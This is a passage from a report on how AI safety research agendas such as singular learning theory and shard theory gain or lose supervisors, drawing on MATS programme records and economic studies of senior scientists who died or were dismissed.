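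Timaeus advertised four posts for April 2025, including one for a research lead who would mentor the others. It wanted applicants to have some familiarity with its research but did not require deep knowledge of singular learning theory. Kosoy, by comparison, required applicants to have proved original theorems before she would train them. Timaeus could use a wider range of people because much of its work consisted of experiments on neural networks. In its first progress report, Timaeus wrote that it had at first been unsure whether anyone could measure the theory's central quantities at a useful scale, and whether the predictions held for realistic models. In its review of 2024, it reported a series of papers that verified key predictions, and methods that now worked on models with billions of parameters.

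These experiments probably made the agenda less dependent on Murfet, because a newcomer can find some mistakes by comparing a prediction with what a network does. Successful tests also gave outsiders a reason to think well of the theory, although correctly predicting how networks learn does not yet show that the theory can make them safe.

Money was still a constraint. Timaeus received only part of the funding it requested in a proposal on Manifund. It went straight to the last of the planned projects, which it carried out with the UK AI Security Institute, partly because of the shortfall and partly because it had found other research possibilities by then.

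The best candidate for a successor is Jesse Hoogland, the executive director of Timaeus. Murfet's forum page, *Daniel Murfet*, describes a 2024 paper on how language models learn to use context, with Hoogland as first author and Murfet as last. Hoogland has since explained the agenda alongside Murfet in The Cognitive Revolution's *Embryology of AI*, and he interviews job candidates for Timaeus. He therefore does at least some of a supervisor's work, though it is harder to say whether anyone he taught can now do the same. By 2026 the agenda had more money and more places for researchers, after people from Timaeus helped found Resolution.

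Murfet's arrival fits the prediction that one trained person can start an agenda somewhere new. But he also had willing junior colleagues, an early grant and a testable theory, and his case cannot show that he would have succeeded without them. CORAL's history suggests that a committed theorist may struggle to expand an agenda without money and experiments.

### A mentor who stayed while the questions changed

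Shard theory is an account of how training forms values in people and AI systems. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), from the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), gives the example of a person who sees a friend smile. The smile is rewarding, so the brain strengthens the thoughts that led to it, such as deciding to tell a joke. Over time this creates a "shard", an influence on decisions that becomes active in similar situations. According to the theory, people and trained AI systems have many such influences rather than a single goal that they pursue everywhere. These shards can compete or bargain with one another. This would weaken a common argument that training will leave an AI with one slightly wrong goal, which it then pursues to the extreme, since an AI with several decent shards might still give weight to human welfare.

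Quintin Pope and Alex Turner developed the theory in 2022. Turner was a postdoc at the Center for Human-Compatible AI. Pope was a doctoral student, and Filan (2023) describes his official research as applying language-processing techniques to biological data. Both were early in their careers, and only Turner went on to mentor newcomers regularly.

Interest in shard theory rose and fell quickly. *Shard Theory*, the LessWrong forum's list of posts on the subject, has 24 posts from 2022, 20 from 2023 (19 of them from before July), six from 2024 and three from 2025. One of the last three is an advertisement for Turner's mentoring. The list depends on people remembering to label their posts, and many of the posts are criticisms or experiments that only touch on the theory. Still, the fall from 24 to three is too large to be due only to labelling.

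Turner moved to experimental work at the end of 2022. He later gave three reasons: he wanted to make a concrete difference while AI was advancing quickly, he was tired of arguing with people online, and the researcher Andrew Critch had persuaded him that such arguments achieved little. Turner remembers Critch advising him to do something other people could not do and let them ask how.

The first experiments were closely tied to shard theory. Turner expected a network trained to solve mazes to have different goals in different situations, and his team found such goals in 2023. The team also found that it could redirect the network by changing its internal activity. It then used a similar method on a language model, adding a "steering vector" to change properties of the text such as how positive it was. Turner considers this a success for shard theory. But other researchers had already coined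 the term "steering vector" in 2022, so shard theory was probably not necessary for finding the technique, even if it did lead Turner to it.

Turner has mentored a MATS group named Team Shard since 2023. In December 2025, he and Cloud were recruiting for the following summer through *Apply for Alignment Mentorship from TurnTrout and Alex Cloud*. Each of them met with every fellow for about 45 minutes a week, in addition to a team lunch, which is far more regular contact than Soares's group had at MIRI.

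The mentoring seems to have worked well. Turner and Alex Cloud report that former fellows found jobs at Anthropic and Redwood Research, and that Lisa Thiergart became a research lead at MIRI. Cloud joined as a fellow in the summer of 2024 and was a co-mentor by the next round. Hardly anyone in the other case reports became a supervisor so quickly. But Cloud is known for work on where in a network particular abilities develop and how to remove them reliably, so Turner had trained someone who could supervise others on questions that were no longer those of shard theory.

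MATS's *Team Shard* still invites theory-minded fellows to help make shard theory more mathematically rigorous. It also lists steering, unlearning and almost any other conceptually motivated experimental research. None of the main results that Turner and Cloud credit to their fellows is a formal version of shard theory. Perhaps the fellows who applied preferred experiments, or their mentors guided them toward experimental work. A fellow who wants a job at an AI company also has good reason to choose a project that will produce a working method.

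Turner had a secure post for most of this period, so losing a host does not explain the change. He resigned from Google DeepMind on 9 June 2026 in protest at Google's contract with the Pentagon, as he recounts in *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit*. By then he had been working mainly on other questions for more than three years. MATS now lists him as an independent researcher and still lists him as a mentor.

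Doubts about the theory's merit may have contributed. In October 2022 Soares argued that rewarding an AI for seeking diamonds would produce an unintelligent robot that steers towards diamonds, and that further training on diamonds would not make it intelligent. Another critic complained that the theory's terms were too vague to tell whether it contradicted other views, and that someone outside the team had written its clearest summary. In 2024 Turner still thought the theory broadly correct, but wished he had stated its claims more precisely and had called it a "frame" instead of a theory.

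More recent opinions are mixed. In *What should we think about shard theory in light of chain-of-thought agents?*, one commenter wrote that the theory describes current language models fairly well, because they do not single-mindedly pursue a goal or their training reward. But the commenter expected this to change as systems become more intelligent and reflect on themselves, in which case the theory would fail just when it is needed for alignment. Another commenter had made a similar criticism, but then noticed that, according to one summary, shard theory itself predicts that the more goal-directed shards will seize power. Disagreement about what the theory says would make it hard for a student to know how to continue it.

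The criticism came in the months before Turner changed direction, as the merit explanation would predict, but his reason for leaving was not that he thought the theory was wrong. The criticism contributed indirectly, because he grew weary of arguing, and there would have been less to argue about if the theory had been clearer or its critics more easily satisfied. The most direct cause was his change of interests. By the definitions used for the other agendas, shard theory is closer to paused than lost, because Turner could still supervise the work and says he hopes to.

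### The three agendas and the five explanations

| Explanation | Learning-theoretic agenda | Singular learning theory | Shard theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too few supervisors | Partly: Kosoy does most of the teaching, but had places she could not fund | An early limit, which Murfet and later hiring eased | No: Turner mentored throughout |
| Doubts about merit | Unclear: donors gave no reasons | Successful tests helped it grow | Some, from 2022 onwards |
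| Lack of money or a host | The clearest limit | A limit at times | No, during the decline |
| Newcomers prefer other work | Unknown | No sign of it | Possible: fellows mostly did experiments |
| Supervisors change interests | No | The reverse: Murfet moved towards alignment | The most direct cause |

Shard theory is the strongest evidence here against the idea that ample supervision is enough to sustain an agenda. Turner had time, fellows and a place to teach, and the agenda faded anyway. One hand-picked case can refute the claim that supervision is always enough, but it cannot show how often agendas fade despite it. Someone seeking support for the supervision explanation could have picked three other agendas.

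All three agendas also left long public records. An agenda that one person pursued for two years and then dropped, without students or forum posts, would be hard to find, and it may be the kind most likely to end for lack of a successor. Choosing well-documented agendas therefore probably makes supervision look less important than it is. The selection can also make supervision look more important than it is, because none of the three cases resembles language processing, a field that had no general shortage of professors. A reader of the dialogue on agent foundations remarked that large language models had made many research agendas in that field irrelevant, because a short prompt now solved the problem better than years of clever ideas.

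Most of the testimony comes from people with something at stake. Kosoy was asking for money when she described CORAL's needs, Timaeus wrote its reviews partly for donors, and Turner explained his change of direction almost two years later. The cases also aren't fully independent. Kosoy and Turner both taught through MATS, and CORAL and Timaeus both sought money on Manifund, so decisions at MATS or Manifund could affect more than one agenda.

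A fairer test would start with a complete list, such as every agenda that had a mentor in MATS in winter 2022. Someone would then follow all of them for ten years, including any that had been forgotten, and record who taught, who stayed and what the mentors were working on by the end.

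## Interviews and programme records: how scarce supervisors are

Each of the four agendas described so far always had at least one known supervisor, so their histories show little about how hard supervisors are to find. MATS has twice interviewed employers and funders about the people AI safety lacks, and its cohorts provide counts of mentors and applicants. This evidence covers the field as a whole much better than it covers theory.

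### What employers told MATS

In the winter and spring of 2024, MATS interviewed 31 people, including senior researchers, heads of organisations, funders and policy experts. Each interview lasted between half an hour and two hours and was given on condition of anonymity. Ryan Kidd, co-executive director of MATS, recalls in The Cognitive Revolution's *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community* that MATS wanted to interview the most senior safety person it could get at every hiring organisation it could find.

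MATS began these interviews to investigate the common claim that a lack of research leaders is the main thing holding AI safety back, and concluded that it was only partly true. Medium-sized organisations did want more leaders, but often cared more about skill in managing people than about deep ideas. Small organisations had usually formed around a founder's vision and had plenty to work on.

To describe what employers wanted, MATS sorted researchers into three types. Connectors link theory to experiment and start new lines of research, Iterators run experiments within existing lines, and Amplifiers manage people and projects. Most organisations wanted Iterators, growing ones also wanted Amplifiers, and few wanted Connectors. Many interviewees said something like "fifty Iterators, ten Amplifiers to manage them, and one or two Connectors". A member of the MATS team thought each agenda could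 probably absorb over a hundred Iterators if it had enough managers and, less importantly, money.

A shortage of managers differs somewhat from a shortage of supervisors, because someone can keep ten experimenters on schedule without being able to tell which question deserves a year's work. A supervisor needs a Connector's judgment as well as some of an Amplifier's skill with people, but employers in 2024 mostly asked for skill with people.

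In late 2025 John Teichman interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders for a second study, and this time MATS called the scarcity of senior people who can supervise others a major bottleneck for technical organisations. Even with funding, a senior researcher can mentor only a few juniors before the quality drops. Organisations therefore look for people who need little supervision, and rely on recommendations from colleagues they trust because they cannot risk a bad hire. AFFINE's organisers also complained that good mentors were scarce. But some larger organisations could have supervised more people and were kept from hiring them by internal limits on staff numbers.

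Opinions about Connectors also seem to have changed. Most of the technical organisations in the second study expected them to become more valuable within two years, as AI took over more of the day-to-day experiments. Employers expected to need fewer juniors for technical work within two to five years, and found experienced engineers much better than juniors at noticing when AI had written bad code. If these forecasts are right, newcomers will need good judgment sooner and have fewer routine jobs where they can develop it. When a reader asked how well the 2024 findings had held up, Teichman's team replied that MATS had not formally checked.

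The two studies are not good evidence that the shortage of supervisors got worse between them. MATS did not ask the same people the same questions both times, and it describes the second study as a synthesis of impressions. It chose the organisations according to its own understanding of the field. MATS also runs a mentoring programme and ended the second report with an appeal for donations, so it has some interest in finding that mentoring is scarce. Employers have little reason to invent the problem, though, and they act on their complaint by turning juniors away.

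The interviews are less useful for theory because MATS mostly asked existing employers. They were unlikely to include a theorist who had just lost a post, as Demski had in the second half of 2024. One commenter compared asking organisations how many Connectors they need to asking a company how many chief executives it wants. In 2024 MATS also defined its subject in a way that favoured theory with a strong basis in experiments, and noted that there were few openings for any other kind. Neither study breaks down its answers by agenda, so we cannot tell from them how many people could supervise agent foundations or whether those people had time to take on a student.

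### More applicants, and many more mentors

The table uses programme records to compare the winter 2023–24 cohort with the one described in MATS's *Summer 2026*. The 2026 applicant total comes from MATS's *B2 — Stream–applicant matching*, a review of how the programme chose its fellows.

| | Winter 2023–24 | Summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 429 | about 2,200 |
| Fellows | 63 | about 120 |
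| Applicants per place | 7 | 18 |
| Mentors | 23 | about 100 |
| Fellows per mentor | 2.7 | 1.2 |

Competition for places grew, but probably by less than these figures suggest. In the earlier cohort, applicants faced demanding questions from individual mentors, which put some people off. In 2026, applicants started with a general form, and a language model removed those who clearly fell below the minimum standard. For a cohort in between, Kidd said that MATS accepted 4% or 5% of everyone who filled in the first form, but about 7% of those who went on to apply to particular mentors, or roughly 14 applicants per place.

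A long queue can result from a shortage of money as well as a shortage of mentors. In winter 2023–24 MATS could not afford to admit all the fellows its mentors wanted, so it rationed places among the mentors, some of whom could have taught more people. Even so, 95% of the mentors said that another fellow would have meant less progress on their own projects.

The number of mentors has since more than quadrupled, while the number of fellows has not quite doubled, but this does not mean that supervision is now plentiful. One large group of mentors shares applicants and often assigns several mentors to a project. The count also includes people who comment on a project once a week, as well as Neel Nanda, who studies the inner workings of AI models and has worked with about sixty MATS fellows.

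Kidd reports that applications to be a mentor are growing by about 50% a year, roughly as fast as applications to be a fellow. He cites an estimate that the field is growing by only about 25% a year. This suggests that jobs are scarcer than mentors. But employers told Kidd that they have money and cannot find good enough people, because each new hire has to justify the time it takes to manage them. If they are right, today's unfilled jobs result partly from too little training in earlier years.

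The programme does produce new supervisors, but they don't always continue their mentor's agenda. Jesse Hoogland was a fellow in winter 2022–23 under Evan Hubinger, whose stream was about deceptive AI, and became a mentor himself a year later. MATS recounts that during the programme he became interested in how AI systems develop as they train. He went on to lead work on singular learning theory, so Hubinger's agenda did not gain a successor. Kidd says that 80% of the first 446 fellows found permanent work in AI safety, but that figure doesn't show how many stayed with their mentor's agenda. In winter 2023–24, far fewer mentors than expected said that the programme had advanced their own agenda. MATS attributed this mainly to first-time mentors expecting too much from ten weeks.

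### Counting the theorists

Of the 23 mentors in winter 2023–24, between one and five were theorists, depending on how strictly the term is defined. Only Vanessa Kosoy clearly worked on agent foundations. Jesse Clifton and Caspar Oesterheld worked on cooperation between AI systems, which is closely related, and Daniel Murfet and David Dalrymple also had mathematical agendas.

Around New Year 2026, Kidd told The Cognitive Revolution that "agency" made up about 12% of the current programme, compared with 27% for evaluations of AI systems and 26% for interpretability, Nanda's field. He described agency as a catch-all for agent foundations and cooperative AI, and he seems to have included research on AI sentience. Two years earlier, Kosoy, Clifton and Oesterheld made up 13% of the mentors. The categories do not match exactly, and reclassifying one mentor would change the earlier share by four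 percentage points, but these figures show no sign that this kind of theory was disappearing from MATS. Because the programme grew, the number of such mentors probably rose.

By autumn 2026 MATS had a separate theory track with eight streams. Demski leads one on agent foundations, and another covers how agents model, threaten and merge with one another. In the other six, fellows might look for mathematical explanations of what neural networks do, study the moral status of AI systems, or design ways for an AI to prove that its answers are correct. A mathematician who spent five years on such proofs would count as a theorist at MATS but could not teach anyone how to choose a problem in agent foundations. A well-staffed theory track can therefore include an agenda with only one or two supervisors.

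Mentors also differ in how many people they can teach. By default, Demski meets each fellow for an hour a week and holds a two-hour group meeting, while the mentor for the stream on multiple agents spends about two days a week with fellows in person. In winter 2023–24, Nanda put a larger group through a month-long remote course, then chose fellows partly by how they did in a research sprint. He also had applicants spend about ten hours on a small open problem. Such a test works in a subject with many problems on which a beginner can make visible progress in that time. Agent foundations has few of those, so a supervisor there can probably train fewer people than one in interpretability.

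### How someone becomes a MATS mentor

In early 2024, people who wanted to be MATS mentors filled in a form, which the heads of the programme reviewed. They considered how much each applicant's research agenda was likely to reduce the risk of catastrophe and what trusted experts thought of it. They also considered its "exploration value", meaning what the field might learn by supporting it and whether it could lead to a new approach if the existing ones failed. The size of the programme depended partly on donors' enthusiasm for the mentors.

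MATS has since handed most of the judging to a committee of 20 to 40 researchers, strategists and heads of organisations, whose ratings largely decide who gets in. MATS then adds what Kidd calls "diversity picks", because it wants a broad range of research and suspects the committee may be biased in some ways.

Kidd compares MATS to an index fund. He thinks the field's central ideas are "still our actual best bets", and would not want a strong experimenter to drop them and try to invent something new. But he also wants some long shots, because if everyone worked on the central ideas and they failed, the field would have nothing else. He expects new ideas to come mostly from people who are already experts in another subject or who have spent years immersed in AI safety. His examples of the latter are Hubinger and Buck Shlegeris, who both spent time at MIRI. If he is right, MIRI helped train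 people who could set research agendas, although these two became known for work outside agent foundations.

This way of choosing mentors makes their numbers hard to interpret. Suppose twelve mentors out of a hundred work on agency. Perhaps only twelve capable people applied and MATS took them all, which would mean supervisors are scarce. Or perhaps forty applied and the committee rated 28 of them too low to accept. Newcomers would find the same twelve mentors either way, but in the second case the shortage would result from the committee's judgment of merit. The diversity picks may have the opposite effect, keeping theorists in the programme whom the committee alone would have rejected.

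Research on AI governance, meaning laws and policies for AI, shows how both causes can operate at once. Kidd said that the committee had tended to rate governance researchers relatively low, and that he thought governance research was harder to do well. There were also few researchers to choose from. In summer 2023 MATS approached seven people working on governance or strategy, and only one was interested in mentoring. For its next cohorts after winter 2023–24 it approached 25, asked them to spread the word, and heard from seven more who were interested. Kidd suggested that other fellowships were already making good use of the available people. None of this can be inferred from the final number of governance mentors, and for theory we have only the final numbers, without the refusals and rejections behind them.

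### Is theory shorter of supervisors than the rest?

Even a severe shortage of supervisors would not by itself explain why some agendas survive and others do not. If every agenda had half the supervisors it could use, the whole field would grow more slowly, but each agenda might keep its share. The supervision explanation works only if theory has a worse shortage than competing agendas or suffers more from the same shortage.

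Theory's small groups and slow feedback suggest that it does suffer more from the shortage of supervisors. According to the 2024 interviews, many would-be Connectors were applying to MATS and similar programmes. MATS thought they could develop only through long discussions with experts, who had little time and often worked in places that outsiders could not easily enter. The supervision explanation predicts this situation, in which many beginners have little access to experts.

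But in the same interviews, few employers wanted to hire Connectors, and funders preferred proposals within a few established directions to many new ones. A beginner who got good supervision might therefore still not have found a job. Employers may have thought the new ideas were poor; one interviewee said there were already a lot of "idea guys" whose ideas weren't very good. Or they may have had no use for even good new ideas, because a founder already supplied all they could use. Having more mentors would not remove either reason.

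There may also be fewer suitable students for theory. MATS asks theory applicants for serious mathematical maturity and the independence to work on open-ended questions, while its description of the empirical track gives relatively little weight to education and seniority. If few people qualify, a theory mentor could have an unfilled place while mentors elsewhere turn away dozens of good applicants.

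### Wentworth's account of why newcomers leave hard problems

John Wentworth, a theorist who was a MATS mentor in 2022, explains the state of the field differently. In his view, newcomers often arrive wanting to work on the central problems of alignment and discover that they have no idea how to make progress. Some give up. Others switch to a problem they can solve and find reasons to think it important. Those who switch get results, which bring them grants and jobs, and later they teach newcomers and help decide which work gets support. Over time, the field fills with people who work on easier problems, even if nobody ever decided that the hard ones were unimportant. Wentworth proposes recruiting people with stronger technical skills, at about the level of a physics postdoc, who have a better chance of making progress on the central problems.

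Some of what MATS has reported fits this. At the end of the winter 2023–24 programme, over 60% of fellows considered their publication record an obstacle to a career in AI safety. That share had fallen during the programme, but had risen in the previous cohort. MATS thought this was because fellows had concentrated on a publishable project instead of changing direction repeatedly or doing work they could not publish. Kidd likewise tells applicants that they need a paper or another tangible result to get hired. A fellow who spent their ten weeks on an unsolved question about trust between agents would be taking a considerable career risk. MATS recognised the problem in 2024, when it wrote that judging Connectors by their short-term output does them a disservice.

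The best reply to Wentworth is that many people choose the easier problems because they think these matter more. According to Kidd, much of the field is trying to build AI systems that are safe enough to use and good enough to speed up alignment research. If this works, such systems could do decades of theoretical work in a short time. Someone who believes this can think the theory is essential and still spend this year on experiments that make the first such systems safer. Thomas Kwa left agent foundations for reasons of this general kind.

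Wentworth could answer that people who drift will sincerely believe their reasons, so their stated motives prove little. That is true, but it makes his account hard to test, because a good argument for changing direction may be worded exactly like a convenient excuse. People also leave theory for work that is not obviously easier. Thomas Larsen was a fellow under Wentworth and then under Soares, and later left MIRI to found an organisation that lobbied for AI policy, which is not a reliable way to get publishable results.

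Wentworth's account and the supervision explanation are partly compatible. A supervisor could most help a newcomer who has no idea how to begin, by suggesting a smaller question that still bears on the large one. If more supervisors would keep such people working on theory, then drift is a symptom of the shortage. But a supervisor can do much less if newcomers lack mathematical skill. The group that Soares supervised kept dropping problems, but he gave it little time, so its example does not settle the question.

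### Records that could separate the explanations

MATS probably already has much of the information needed. Since summer 2026 it has reviewed applications centrally, and applicants say at the start which tracks interest them. It could count the people in each track who met the standard but were turned away only because no mentor had room. If the supervision explanation is right, this should happen more often in theoretical work than in experimental work. In winter 2023–24 the acceptance rate ranged from 2.6% for one mentor to 33% for another, and it would help to know where the theory mentors fell in that range.

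If the merit explanation is correct, mentor records should show either that theorists applied to teach and the committee rated their agendas too low to accept them, or that theorists had places that good applicants turned down because they doubted the work. MATS held its first open round of mentor applications around the end of 2025, so from then on there should be a list of the people it rejected as well as those it accepted. If Wentworth is right, able people get a place with a theorist, start on a hard problem and then switch to an easier one, even though their mentor would gladly have kept them. Checking this would require comparing fellows' first research plans with their work several years later.

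The committee's ratings also make it possible to compare would-be mentors who narrowly got in with those who narrowly missed, since the committee rated them almost equally. If the agendas of those who got in had clearly more successors five or ten years later, access to trainees would be the likely reason. The comparison would have to exclude the diversity picks, who get in whatever their rating, and account for rejected mentors who teach elsewhere. Each cohort has only a handful of theorists, perhaps one or two of them near the cutoff, so a reliable answer would require many cohorts or a much larger field.

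## Natural experiments: when senior scientists die or are dismissed

A supervisor may leave an agenda for reasons that concern the work itself, as Christiano and MIRI's leaders did. If the agenda then declines, it is hard to separate the effect of losing the person from the effect of whatever made them leave. A sudden death, such as from a heart attack, avoids this problem because it is unrelated to the quality of the research programme. Economists call such events natural experiments because chance, or an outside power, removes senior scientists roughly as an experimenter would if choosing them at random.

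A comparison group is still necessary because the people left behind would have changed anyway. Suppose a dead scientist's colleagues published ten papers a year before the death and eight a year afterwards, while similar colleagues of a living scientist went from ten to nine. The estimated effect of the death is (8 − 10) − (9 − 10) = −1, a loss of one paper a year rather than two. This method, called difference in differences, assumes that both groups would have followed the same trend if the scientist had not died.

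The result also depends on whether one counts the work of a lineage or of a field. A lineage is a supervisor, the people they trained and the close colleagues who share their way of working. A field is a set of questions, whoever works on them. If outsiders take up a dead scientist's questions with different methods, the field may flourish while the lineage dies out. A research agenda includes methods and standards as well as questions, so it is closer to a lineage than to a field.

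### Coauthors lose ideas more than access to money

In *Superstar Extinction*, Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang (2008) studied the coauthors of eminent life scientists who died. They began with 10,349 elite scientists in the United States, about 5% of the profession, chosen by funding, citations, patents, prizes and similar signs of standing. Of these, 248 died between 1979 and 2003, aged 67 or younger and still active in research. They then read obituaries and removed 136 people whose colleagues could have expected the death and prepared for it. The remaining 112 died at an average age of 57 and had about 140 papers and 47 coauthors each.

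The study traced 5,267 of these coauthors on the faculties of American medical schools and matched nearly all of them with a coauthor of a living eminent scientist. The two coauthors in each pair were at similar career stages, had published at similar rates until the death, and had similar histories of working with their eminent scientist. The study measured how many papers each coauthor published per year, giving more weight to papers in frequently cited journals.

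The statistical model estimates the change in the logarithm of expected output. The coefficient for the years after a death was −0.086, which means output fell by about 8.2% (e^−0.086 ≈ 0.918). Part of the fall came from losing a coauthor, but output fell by about 5% even without counting papers written with the star. When the economists gave the comparison group invented dates of death, they found no effect.

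The fall showed no sign of recovery. It took three or four years to become statistically clear, whereas grief would probably have had its greatest effect at the start. Azoulay and colleagues suggest that coauthors take some years to use up the star's last ideas, and may not fully feel the loss until they next apply for a grant.

The 8% fall occurred even though the average coauthor had written fewer than three papers with the star, the last of them about nine years before the death. The table, calculated from the study's coefficients, compares particular groups of coauthors with everyone else.

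| Group of coauthors | Fall in the group's output | Fall for other coauthors | Evidence that the two differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worked on the topics closest to the star's | 17% | 6% | Moderate |
| Had a star who was among the most cited | 11% | 3% | Weak |
| Had a star who was among the best funded | 9% | 7% | None |
| Worked at the star's institution | 5% | 9% | None |
| Had trained under the star | 3% | 8% | None |

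Coauthors lost most when they worked on topics similar to the star's, as measured by the overlap between the subject keywords of their papers. The size of the star's grants and whether the star had recently helped decide who got grants made little difference. This suggests that coauthors had depended on the star more for ideas than for access to resources, although the star might still have helped them in ways the study could not measure, such as by influencing journal editors. There is also weak evidence that personal contact mattered. Coauthors who had only ever appeared with the star in the middle of an author list, and so had probably had little contact with them, showed no loss.

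The economists conclude that when a star dies, "part of the scientific field to which he contributed dies along with him". This is too strong for a study that followed only coauthors and found a fall of 5 to 8%. They acknowledge at the end that another group might slowly expand to replace the one that shrank.

The study cannot show whether former students cope better than other coauthors, though the last row of the table might suggest that they do. Only about 8% of the coauthors were former trainees, and the economists had to infer who they were from the order of names on early papers. All of them already had faculty posts, and the study left out anyone who was in the first few years of their career when the star died. A student who gave up research after losing a supervisor would not appear in the data. The effect was larger for younger coauthors and became indistinguishable from zero for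 those more than 25 years past their last degree. If this pattern extends to people younger than those in the sample, students should suffer more than established colleagues.

### Mathematics students after 1933

Studying the effect on students requires an event that removed professors while the students were still working on their degrees. One such event was a law the Nazi government passed in April 1933, which expelled Jewish and "politically unreliable" people from the civil service, to which most German professors belonged. *Quality Matters* (Waldinger, 2010) examined the law's effects on doctoral students in mathematics.

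By the end of 1934, 41 of the 224 mathematicians with the right to lecture at German universities had lost their posts. They were 43 on average, seven years younger than those who stayed, and had written nearly half of all 224 mathematicians' recent work, weighted by citations. Göttingen lost ten of its 17 mathematicians. When the Nazi education minister asked David Hilbert in 1934 how mathematics was doing at Göttingen now that it was free of Jewish influence, Hilbert replied, "There is really none any more." Berlin lost five of its 13 mathematicians, but 15 of the 33 departments lost nobody.

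Comparing students at good and bad departments would exaggerate the importance of professors, because able students seek out good departments. Waldinger therefore first calculated how much the dismissals had changed each department's average quality, measured by citations to its members' papers from 1925 to 1932. Quality fell sharply at Göttingen but rose slightly at some departments that had lost less-cited people. He then tested whether students' later success followed these changes, after allowing for each department's usual level and the students' graduation year.

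The sample was all 690 people who received a doctorate in mathematics from a German university between 1923 and 1938. An increase of one standard deviation in faculty quality raised a student's chance of publishing the dissertation in a top journal by 13 percentage points, compared with an average of 24%. It also raised the chance of becoming a full professor by 10 points, compared with an average of 19%, and lifetime citations by 6.3, compared with an average of about 11. A fall of the same size in faculty quality would therefore cut an average student's chance of a full professorship by about half.

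This effect would be very large in a small agenda. In the earlier worked example, halving the share of trainees who become supervisors would reduce m from 1.2 to 0.6, and the agenda would certainly die out unless outsiders joined it. But the comparison is loose, because a German student could become a professor without continuing any of their supervisor's work.

Times Higher Education reports that the students whose careers suffered most had been working under highly cited professors, and that having more students per remaining teacher did not explain the harm. If this also holds elsewhere, a programme cannot easily make up for losing one excellent supervisor by hiring two ordinary ones. Most vacancies lasted for years because few suitable mathematicians were available and the German states did not want to pay both a pension and a salary for the same chair. A successor often had to wait until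 the dismissed professor gave up the pension.

Waldinger estimated the effect of a whole department's quality, so his results do not isolate the effect of losing one's own supervisor. They may also understate the harm because the records include only students who finished their degrees. Nazi rule changed students' lives in many other ways, but the government imposed its general policies on all universities, including those that had lost nobody. The results did not change when Waldinger excluded Jewish students, whom the government increasingly persecuted and drove abroad.

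### Why the professors who stayed were less affected

The same dismissals had little measurable effect on the departments' remaining professors. Waldinger (2009), in *Peer Effects in Science*, followed physicists, chemists and mathematicians at the 33 universities from 1925 to 1938. He compared scientists whose departments had lost colleagues with those whose departments had not, and found no evidence that losing good local colleagues reduced a scientist's output, even when he counted only colleagues in the same specialism. According to the published version, *Peer Effects in Science* (2012), even very good scientists did not affect the productivity of those around them.

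Losing a coauthor of average quality, by contrast, reduced a scientist's output by about 13% in physics and 16.5% in chemistry, according to the 2009 draft. The whole effect came from people who had written together in the previous four years. These losses are larger than the 8% among American life scientists, probably in part because most of the American collaborations had ended long before the death. Waldinger could not repeat the calculation for mathematicians because they rarely wrote papers together. But mathematics students clearly depended on their professors, so people in a subject can depend on one another even when they rarely write joint papers.

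An abstract of an earlier version of *Peer Effects in Science* attributes the contrast to young researchers not yet having a professional network outside their university. Established professors in 1934 could write to colleagues in other cities, and many often did, while students had to rely on people in their own department. Dismissed supervisors could seldom help from a distance, because most soon left Germany and those who stayed could not use university resources.

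Departments as a whole were slow to recover. In *Bombs, brains, and science*, Waldinger (2016) compared the effects of the dismissals with those of the bombing of German universities in the Second World War. Losing 10% of a department's human capital, meaning its scientists and their abilities, reduced its output by 0.2 standard deviations in the short run, and the reduction persisted in the long run. Losing 10% of its physical capital reduced output by only 0.05 standard deviations, and only temporarily.

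This is compatible with his finding about colleagues. A department of ten that loses three people will publish less even if each of the other seven publishes as much as before. The persistence of the effect needs another explanation, because universities eventually filled the posts. Good scientists may attract other good scientists, so a department that lost its best people may have found it harder to recruit for a long time. Students who received weaker training may also have become weaker candidates for later vacancies.

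### Students can do well while a lineage ends

Students do not always suffer when they lose a supervisor, despite the German results. A contributor to Plantae's *View From the Trenches*, an advice column for plant scientists, describes a research group whose adviser died. The students merged with another laboratory and changed their projects to fit. Two and a half years later, all of them had finished their doctorates or were about to. They had one another, a supportive doctoral programme, and another laboratory close enough in subject to take them.

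This was a good outcome for the students, but possibly not for their adviser's agenda. A laboratory that takes in someone else's students naturally steers them towards problems it knows how to supervise, so they may never work on the questions their first adviser would have given them.

Students often leave a supervisor's topics even when the supervisor has not died or been dismissed. *The independence paradox in scientific careers* (2024) finds that researchers tend to begin on their mentors' topics and later have more impact with new ones. It gives the example of a mentor named Levi, whose students built on his work, moved into separate fields and became better known than he was. This is a correlation, and the most able students may be the most likely to move to new topics. Still, students can succeed without continuing their supervisor's research, so their later success is a poor measure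 of whether the agenda survived.

### Newcomers after a star's death

The 2008 study of coauthors could not show whether other people took over the dead scientists' subjects. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, by Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, examined this question. The title comes from a remark, attributed to the physicist Max Planck, that new ideas win when their opponents die and not when those opponents change their minds. The economists identified the subfields in which 452 eminent life scientists had been publishing shortly before their premature deaths. They compared these with similar subfields that had not lost a star, and counted papers by the star's former collaborators separately from papers by everyone else.

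Papers by collaborators fell steeply after a death. Papers by other scientists rose by 8.6% on average, were unusually likely to become highly cited, and came more often from people who had not worked in the subfield before. The 8.6% excludes collaborators' papers, so it does not measure the growth of the whole subfield. The economists conclude that leading scientists tend to keep control of their fields "a bit too long".

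Together, the two studies found that collaborators' output on all subjects fell by only 5 to 8%, but their papers in the star's subfields dropped steeply. Some of this drop consists of papers they would have written with the star. The rest probably means that many collaborators kept working but moved to other subjects. The samples differ, so the comparison is rough. If this interpretation is right, a lineage can disperse within a few years even though its members are all still employed and nobody has found anything wrong with the ideas.

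This is some of the best evidence that losing a senior person can reduce work on an agenda regardless of its merit, which is one part of the supervision explanation. But the newcomers suggest that the subject itself doesn't depend on that person. Other scientists entered it and did well-regarded work, and apparently did more of it once the star was gone. The star may have discouraged them by controlling grants and reviews, or simply by being so far ahead that competing seemed pointless.

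It is less certain that the newcomers' ideas were better. Undark's *Do the Deaths of Top Scientists Make Way for New Growth?* (2019) reports that the economists found no sign that the new papers were particularly disruptive. Azoulay thinks they are probably what the philosopher Thomas Kuhn called normal science, the gradual shifting of a consensus, rather than revolutions. Citations are also an imperfect measure of quality. *Limited Diffusion of Scientific Knowledge Forecasts Collapse*, which uses the same kind of data, corrects for the known tendency of a subfield's citations to rise after a star dies. Some of that rise may come from tributes to the dead scientist.

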